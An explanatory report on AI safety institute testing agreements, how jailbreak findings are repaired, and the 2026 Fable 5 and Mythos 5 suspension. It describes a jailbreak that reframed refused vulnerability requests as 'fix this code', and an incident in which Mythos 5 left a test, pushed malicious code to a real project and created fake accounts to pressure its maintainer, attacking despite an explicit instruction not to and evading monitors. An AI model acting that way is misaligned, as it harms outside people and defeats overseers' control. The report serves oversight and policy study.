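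The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, made a similar criticism in July. It found UK AISI technically excellent but "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It proposed a new regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release, and step in when someone identifies a harm. Narayan had told the human rights committee that he saw no reason to change UK AISI's design. By July he was "not at all ruling out" giving it a basis in law at some point, but he thought any change had to preserve the access Britain already had.

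None of the memoranda requires a developer to report an incident. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan in September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). OpenAI's memorandum with Britain had been in place for a year when she asked.

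The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 has also made it less clear whom a developer should tell. Its work has gone to three departments, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. SC Magazine UK reported that cybersecurity policy is now in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, separate from UK AISI. The secretary of state entered the Google DeepMind memorandum on behalf of the Crown, so it presumably passes to whichever minister took over the work. But the published text still gives only DSIT's old Whitehall address, with no named contact.

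### Deals in other countries

If Narayan was right about pre-release access, institutes outside Britain and the United States can test closed frontier models only after release. Their agreements nevertheless cover released models in hardly any more detail.

Canada comes closest, though because of a mass shooting and not a testing agreement. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had banned the suspected attacker from ChatGPT the previous June over worrying conversations but had not told the police before the killings, according to CKOM. The company offered some commitments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, complained that they came without "a detailed plan" for carrying them out and arranged to speak to Sam Altman, Global News reported.

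On that call Altman agreed to set up a direct point of contact with the national police and refer users in distress to local support services, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. He also agreed to report on the systems OpenAI was developing to identify dangerous users. Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model and advise his office. By 10 April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, Solomon said in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*.

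This episode has several elements of an emergency term, including a named contact, changes to a live service, and a public institute that examines the product and reports to a minister. But the minister secured these measures by publicly pressing a company under heavy criticism, after people had died. The measures also concern dangerous users more than a dangerous model. The contact is with the police, who can visit a suspect but may not be the right people to judge whether a classifier works.

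The Australian Government (2026) published the full text of its memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April. The parties plan "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of emerging capabilities and risks. The memorandum is "not intended to have legal effect", though the parties may make separate arrangements for particular areas.

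Anthropic (2026) described the same deal more warmly, as centred on a commitment to work with the institute. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that the company also promised to take part in joint safety and security evaluations, but the signed text does not mention them. The texts of the American agreements are unpublished, and they too could contain less than the publicity suggests, as well as more.

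South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic in June 2026. According to the ministry's account in DigitalToday, the two sides will assess the risk of misuse in Korean, attack autonomous agents to find their weaknesses, and share information about cyber threats. Testing deployed models in Korean matters because safeguards that hold in English sometimes fail in other languages. The ministry did not describe what Anthropic would do if a safeguard failed.

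The remaining deals do not touch released models, at least in their public summaries:

- South Korea's institute and OpenAI will develop evaluation methods that reflect the Korean language and society, according to The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). They had still to settle the tasks and schedule when they signed, as DigitalToday reported.
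- Japan's institute has memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its official summaries, Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) and Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), cover exchanging views and good practice on evaluation.
- Singapore and Microsoft are only exploring how to get access to frontier models for testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). Singapore's agreement with OpenAI is about applying AI, as MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) makes plain.
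- In India, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with government agencies on science and education at the February 2026 summit, Axios (2026) reported. No testing agreement with an Indian institute has come to light.

### Agreements between governments

Institutes also sign memoranda with each other. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and to "share model access", according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information on emerging risks and good testing practice. The Australian institute was still being set up at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Canadian and South Korean institutes agreed to a similar exchange in July, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada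 and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

No developer is a party to these agreements, so they cannot bind one, but they could still be useful in an emergency. If UK AISI found a serious jailbreak in an American model and the developer did nothing, UK AISI could take the finding to CAISI, whose parent department can restrict exports. The unpublished access arrangements presumably determine whether UK AISI may pass on details that the developer gave it in confidence.

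### The agreements compared

The table covers the company agreements that relate, even loosely, to released models. A point is "stated" if the text or an official summary contains it, "implied" if general wording probably covers it, "silent" if the full text is public and lacks it, and "unpublished" if the full text is not public and no official summary mentions it. For legal force, "stated" means that the text expressly rules it out, and "implied" means that the description of the deal suggests there is none.

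The first US column covers the original memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the second covers CAISI's current agreements with all five developers. The Canadian column covers OpenAI's commitments after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and its entries on notice and contact both concern the police.

| | US 2024 | US 2026 | UK–Anthropic | UK–OpenAI | UK–Google DeepMind | Australia–Anthropic | South Korea–Anthropic | Canada–OpenAI |
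|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Stated | Stated | Implied | Implied | Implied | Silent | Implied | Unpublished |
| Testing after release | Stated | Stated | Implied | Implied | Implied | Silent | Implied | Implied |
| Information sharing | Implied | Stated | Implied | Stated (optional) | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Incident notice | Unpublished | Unpublished | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Unpublished | Implied |
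| Emergency contact | Unpublished | Unpublished | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Unpublished | Stated |
| Deadline | Unpublished | Unpublished | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Restriction | Unpublished | Unpublished | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Return to service | Unpublished | Unpublished | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Unpublished | Unpublished |
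| Term and exit | Unpublished | Unpublished | Silent | Silent | Stated (term only) | Silent | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Legal force | Implied | Implied | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied | Implied |

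## How a test finding changes a released model

Institutes and developers have worked out a routine for responding to bad test results, although the published agreements do not set one out. The testers tell the developer's engineers about a weakness, and the engineers judge how serious it is and change the product if they think it worthwhile. Both sides take part voluntarily, so either can stop the process at any step.

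Most of the evidence comes from two company posts published on 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institutes added little. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the work was voluntary and referred readers to the companies for details, as NIST did. The companies had an incentive to choose examples that ended well, so the repairs they describe are probably faster and more successful than average.

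### What testers found in 2025

The best-documented repair concerns ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for a user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product that OpenAI released in July 2025. It found two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

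CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws because other protections in the product would block an attack. After more work, its team developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI did not say whether any criminal had found them first.

The other two projects tested safeguards over longer periods. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

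| | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | CAISI | UK AISI | CAISI and UK AISI |
| In service when tested | Yes, after early access | For part of the time | For part of the time |
| Flaws | Two | More than a dozen reports | "A range", with no count |
| Severity | Control of a user's session, about 50% success | Included universal jailbreaks, no ratings | Included universal jailbreaks, no ratings |
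| Time to fix | One business day | Not stated | Not stated |
| Interruption to service | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Only the first column describes a flaw that certainly affected a product in use and has a known repair time. UK AISI found many of the flaws in prototypes, and OpenAI did not say how many of the reports also applied to products customers were using. Anthropic wrote that government testers found weaknesses "both before and after deployment" but did not separate the two groups.

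### Access and discovery

A developer first has to decide how much access to give the testers. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also turned off selected protections for the testers, including account bans, and let them read the chains of thought of the models that monitor conversations. Anthropic gave the institutes models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how its safeguards were built, and the scores its classifiers assigned during tests.

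If a developer refuses, the institute can still attack the product as a customer, but the developer may stop it early. Towards the end of the OpenAI project, developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI expected its monitoring to detect a malicious user doing this, and expected to ban them eventually. It would presumably have banned a government tester with an ordinary account too.

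Privileged access also gives a developer a reason to discount what the testers find. OpenAI noted that malicious users would find some of the failures much harder to discover without the same access. That may justify a slower repair. But attackers are numerous and patient, and CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent shows that even experts can wrongly dismiss a flaw as harmless.

The process can also stop because the institute has turned to other work. An institute that moved all its specialists to the next model on release day would find few flaws in the current one. OpenAI and UK AISI deliberately avoided tying their project to a single launch, so testing continued after the products came out.

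### Reporting the flaw

UK AISI and OpenAI's technical teams met about once a week, and Anthropic had daily communication channels with the institutes during critical phases. In practice, testers have contacts at the developers, even though no public agreement names any.

However, these are working relationships between people during a project, and it is unclear whether anyone would answer on a weekend or between projects. The contacts are also engineers, who can patch a classifier but presumably could not suspend a flagship product without asking an executive.

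No public term requires an institute to warn anyone else, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or a rival developer whose product may have the same flaw. The public learned about the ChatGPT Agent flaws about two months after CAISI's July work. Some delay is normal in computer security, where researchers usually keep a flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were exploring how far this practice could apply to AI safeguards, according to a summary on UK AISI's blog. The drawback is that the public may never learn about a flaw the developer doesn't fix.

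### Judging how serious it is

OpenAI decided how urgent each of UK AISI's reports was and supplied the definition of biological misuse that the testers used. Its post describes three kinds of fix that followed from "some" of the reports, but does not make clear whether every report led to one. A developer can rank a report as minor and leave the product unchanged, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

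Severity depends on how much harm an attack could do and how likely someone is to carry it out. Institutes know more about the harm, while developers know more about the likelihood because they can see what their users are attempting. A good judgement needs both kinds of knowledge, but the developer makes the final decision and loses money if a product has to be restricted. No one proposed a common scale of jailbreak severity until 2026.

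### Changing the live product

The repairs described in both posts were among the milder steps a developer can take. Some of UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to fix the product's engineering, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also corrected configuration errors that had let harmful inputs or outputs bypass moderation.

Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but when a universal jailbreak exposed a whole class of them, it decided that a patch would be inadequate and restructured its safeguards. It did not say how long this took, but a redesign must take far longer than a day. The ChatGPT Agent repair may have been quick because the attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which engineers can often fix directly in the code. To correct a classifier, they instead have to train it on new examples and then check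 that it has not started blocking harmless requests.

In Anthropic's last example, which was still unfinished, the testers had "recently" produced an effective universal jailbreak, and the company wrote that it was using this to improve its safeguards. Anthropic did not specify whether the jailbreak worked on the classifiers then in service. If it did, customers were using a model that the company and two governments knew how to break. Leaving the model running may well have been reasonable, since only a few trusted people had the method. But a temporary restriction might be considered in such a case, and Anthropic seems to have decided alone to keep the model running.

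### Checking the repair

UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again, over several rounds. OpenAI reported that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end, and universal jailbreaks took sophisticated techniques to find. This is better evidence than a developer's own assurance, because the same testers who had broken the safeguards tried to break them again.

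Testers could still break the repaired safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Such repairs make attacks harder to carry out and easier to notice, but not impossible, so fixing a jailbreak is less conclusive than fixing an ordinary software bug.

Retesting is voluntary, like the other steps, and without it the process ends when the developer declares the problem solved. OpenAI did not say whether CAISI checked the one-day repair to ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic continued to give both institutes its latest classifiers, which allowed them to check earlier repairs, and CAISI retested Claude Fable 5's safeguards in connection with the June 2026 suspension.

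### Claude Mythos 5 and the July 2026 incident

All the 2025 repairs were to protections around a model. In July 2026, UK AISI found a problem in how a model itself behaved, and the usual routine was much less suited to handling it.

The institute had set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which was then its usual practice. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, found that in ten of the 122 runs a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,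 and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The actions began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. This is the only reported restriction on a model in this case. The institute also worked with GitHub, which hosts the project's code, to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users the model had contacted.

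Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, through a programme for defensive cybersecurity work called Project Glasswing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI stressed that nobody could buy the models in the configurations it had tested. However, iTnews reported that Mythos 5 comes without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. The version that invited customers used may therefore have been closer to the tested one than the institute's wording suggests.

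On the day of the disclosure, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely and said it would conduct its own inquiry, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The company was already examining its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four separate cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

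For the British incident, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. They also arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the case. On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published their findings, in UK AISI (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither has announced a suspension of Mythos 5 or a request for one.

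UK AISI was not well placed to make such a request because its own choices had contributed to the incident. It had allowed internet access and, in some runs, misconfigured the task, making it falsely appear to the model to have no solution within the rules. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, criticised the lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

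But faulty test design does not fully explain the behaviour, and follow-up research made it look more worrying. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding increasing evidence that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. With several additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Yet it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked despite recognising the harm.

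A developer cannot easily fix this in a model already in use. Classifiers may block some of the resulting attacks, and an operator can restrict what an agent can reach. The tendency itself probably comes from training, so a lasting fix will likely require a new or retrained model, and customers may keep using the old one in the meantime. Järviniemi and colleagues warned that monitoring, an obvious stopgap, may also fail. Anthropic had concluded from an earlier incident of its own that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

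Such a repair is also hard to check. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, did not attack in this experiment. The researchers thought this might be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. An institute can retest a classifier by attacking it again, but when it retests a model's conduct, it has to work out whether the model has improved or has become better at recognising tests.

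### GPT-6.2 Astra and the December 2026 result

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, before UK AISI reported on 1 December that the model had beaten Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models beat the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

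The test network was meant to resemble a well-run company's. Its designers had modelled likely threats, put the design through a security review and not deliberately left a way in, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report. But nobody was defending the network during the test, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. UK AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, and cautioned that the result does not reflect how the models perform in public use.

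The test measured an ability and did not reveal a flaw for OpenAI to repair. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards around that ability while preparing Astra for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past the model's own refusals, though other layers of protection may stop many of those. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. UK AISI's result provides no evidence about how well these protections work.

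OpenAI had also considered this risk before the result. Under its own policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out this level, and chose to release the model with extra safeguards. UK AISI considered its December result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

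OpenAI does not appear to have restricted either model in the days after the report. The government instead directed its advice at possible victims, with the NCSC telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

### Has an institute ever asked for a restriction?

These cases show that institutes can get developers to fix weaknesses. In these cases or any others, no institute is publicly known to have asked a developer to switch off a feature, limit who could use a model, or suspend it. The titles and summaries of posts listed on UK AISI's blog from February 2024 to late October 2026 mention no such request.

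It can be hard to tell a repair from a restriction. When CAISI told OpenAI that attackers could take over ChatGPT Agent sessions, it was in effect asking for a change to a product already in use, whether or not it said so. There is no record of a request that would have visibly lost the developer customers or revenue.

The lack of a public case is very weak evidence about mild requests, because outsiders would probably not hear of them. Developers adjust their classifiers and usage limits all the time, so a change an institute had requested would look like any other update. The findings are also confidential, and neither side has much reason to publicise a request.

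An institute is unlikely to have quietly secured the suspension of a widely used model, because customers would complain and journalists would ask why if it disappeared for several days. A model offered only to invited organisations, as Mythos 5 was, could go offline without attracting as much attention. A refused request would be the hardest to detect, because the model would not change and neither side would gain by announcing the disagreement.

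## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to get two released models restricted. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), it had never before used them to halt a commercial model already in wide public use. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI throughout, but no public account describes the agreement as playing a part in the decision or in the warning Anthropic received. CAISI's only documented contribution during the suspension was testing the safeguards.

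### The release and the Amazon report

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company rated better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale, while only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received the less protected Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

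Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government did not object.

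Some officials were already uneasy about who was using Mythos. Earlier in the spring, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the Mythos model of the time, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecoms company and that Anthropic quickly did so, according to a source close to Anthropic. This request to restrict a model already in service succeeded, but it affected only one customer and may have been backed by a threat. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House said it had threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without needing the threat.

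Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, produced the report that led to the suspension. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the model's first days on sale and found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic gave a copy of the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, and she described the method in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked three Claude models to look for security problems in it. When Fable 5 refused, the researchers told the models to "fix this code" instead. They then took several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts that test whether a fix works.

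Anthropic described the result as slightly more serious. Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models.

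Nolan relays a different version from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's only public comment, that governments often seek its advice on security risks, fits this version a little better. Amazon had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five others had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it such a workaround. The warning did not pass through CAISI in any of these accounts.

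### Friday 12 June

The two sides agree that the government first asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily, but they dispute nearly everything else that happened in the hours before the order.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pull the new model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and supplied no details. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

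Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Politico's account.

The formal letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. By about 10 pm the company had shut down both models for everyone, but its other models remained available.

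The suspension stopped developers' automated work partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. French politicians took the shutdown as a warning against relying on technology that another country can switch off.

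### Eighteen days of talks

Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, represented the government in calls on Saturday, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic sent Tom Brown, a co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy. By Sunday the company's senior technical staff were in Washington. They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, and a source told Reuters that Cairncross joined them. Axios reported that Anthropic also had meetings planned with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

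The press reports of these meetings do not mention CAISI. Anthropic later named CAISI and Cairncross's office among the bodies it had worked with, but it was describing ten weeks of contact over the administration's wider policy on frontier models. Most of that contact took place before the suspension, so the list does not show who took part in the negotiations.

Herrera and Nolan found that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By Thursday, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

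Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. In a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Because the exemption covered whole organisations, Anthropic no longer had to know which of a listed customer's employees were foreign.

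Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved its return as of 27 June, although other agencies had already decided that it was safe.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had added a new classifier and promised closer cooperation with the government. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to its other Glasswing partners, so some restriction seems to have continued by agreement after the legal order ended.

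### The is-informed letter

Under US export controls, a company needs a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes rules and lists showing all exporters what needs a licence. An is-informed letter is a faster, private way to tell a single company that a given export now needs one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

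According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds. The first was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be diverted to military-intelligence users or uses in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The second was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, and five senators later called it "an infrequently used authority" in the August letter published by the U.S. Senate.

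The letter did not explain how a jailbreak found in an American company's laboratory created a risk of foreign espionage. Officials presumably reasoned that if Amazon could get past the safeguards, so could an intelligence service using an account in someone else's name. Anthropic already barred access from within China, but a determined state could get around that block.

Lawyers had several doubts about the letter.

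- **Its reach.** The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown called this unprecedented, while accepting that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the stated fear some factual basis.
- **Remote access.** BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export, and Fable 5's users never receive the model. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing law may not cover it.
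- **The item itself.** An earlier rule, which the administration had chosen not to enforce, covered model weights. The June letter appeared to treat the model as a controlled technology.
- **Procedure.** Members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the action had no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

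Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also questioned whether it could survive a free-speech challenge, because courts have treated published computer code as speech. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Courts often decline to rule on an order the government has already withdrawn, so these questions may remain open.

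Anthropic complied anyway. A company facing criminal penalties has a strong reason to obey an order before challenging it, even if it expects to win in court. In an emergency, a legally doubtful order therefore has much of the effect of a valid one.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped service for everyone

The letter did not bar Americans from using either model. But US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Giving a French engineer in Boston access to either model therefore counted as an export, even if she worked for an American company and never left the country.

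Anthropic could see where a customer paid from and roughly where a request came from, but neither shows citizenship. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to check the nationality of a very large number of users, including each person behind a shared company account. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to do this in real time. The ban on its foreign staff may also have made the models hard to run, since many of the company's employees were born abroad.

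Anthropic therefore chose to comply by shutting the models down, which officials had asked for by telephone that afternoon. Officials may have chosen a rule about foreigners because they had no obvious power to suspend a model outright, though none has said so.

### Was the order justified?

The government's case depended on the capability gap between Fable 5 and other models. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration before release. If safeguards are all that keep the public from unusually dangerous abilities, a quick bypass is worrying even when its first output is minor. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the government asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he refused.

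Anthropic replied that the report's findings were not specific to Fable 5. In its own tests, less capable models, including its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model, reproduced the one demonstration of an exploit. On 12 June, the company had argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases by every frontier developer if the same standard applied to all of them.

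Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside evidence supports it. Luta Security's account of the paper describes ordinary defensive work, and Johnson wrote in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* that by all accounts the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge. The public evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers had obtained, but is less informative about what a persistent attacker might have obtained next.

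More than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking for the controls to be lifted. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, led the group. According to SC Media, the signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review. The signatories know from experience what defenders lose when a model is withdrawn, but their view of the Amazon report carries less weight because, apart from Moussouris, they had not read it. She believed she was the only outside expert who had.

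The government may have had other evidence. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos. That would explain the reference to foreign military intelligence much better than the Amazon report does. But it is unclear which group this was or how officials knew, and Anthropic said the White House did not raise Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

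It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be roughly right if Anthropic declined to withdraw the models within 90 minutes but was willing to discuss a fix.

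Anthropic had fought the administration for months before the suspension. It would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government responded by naming it a supply-chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that this hostility raised "serious questions" about the motive. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration, said he could not tell whether the government's action was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

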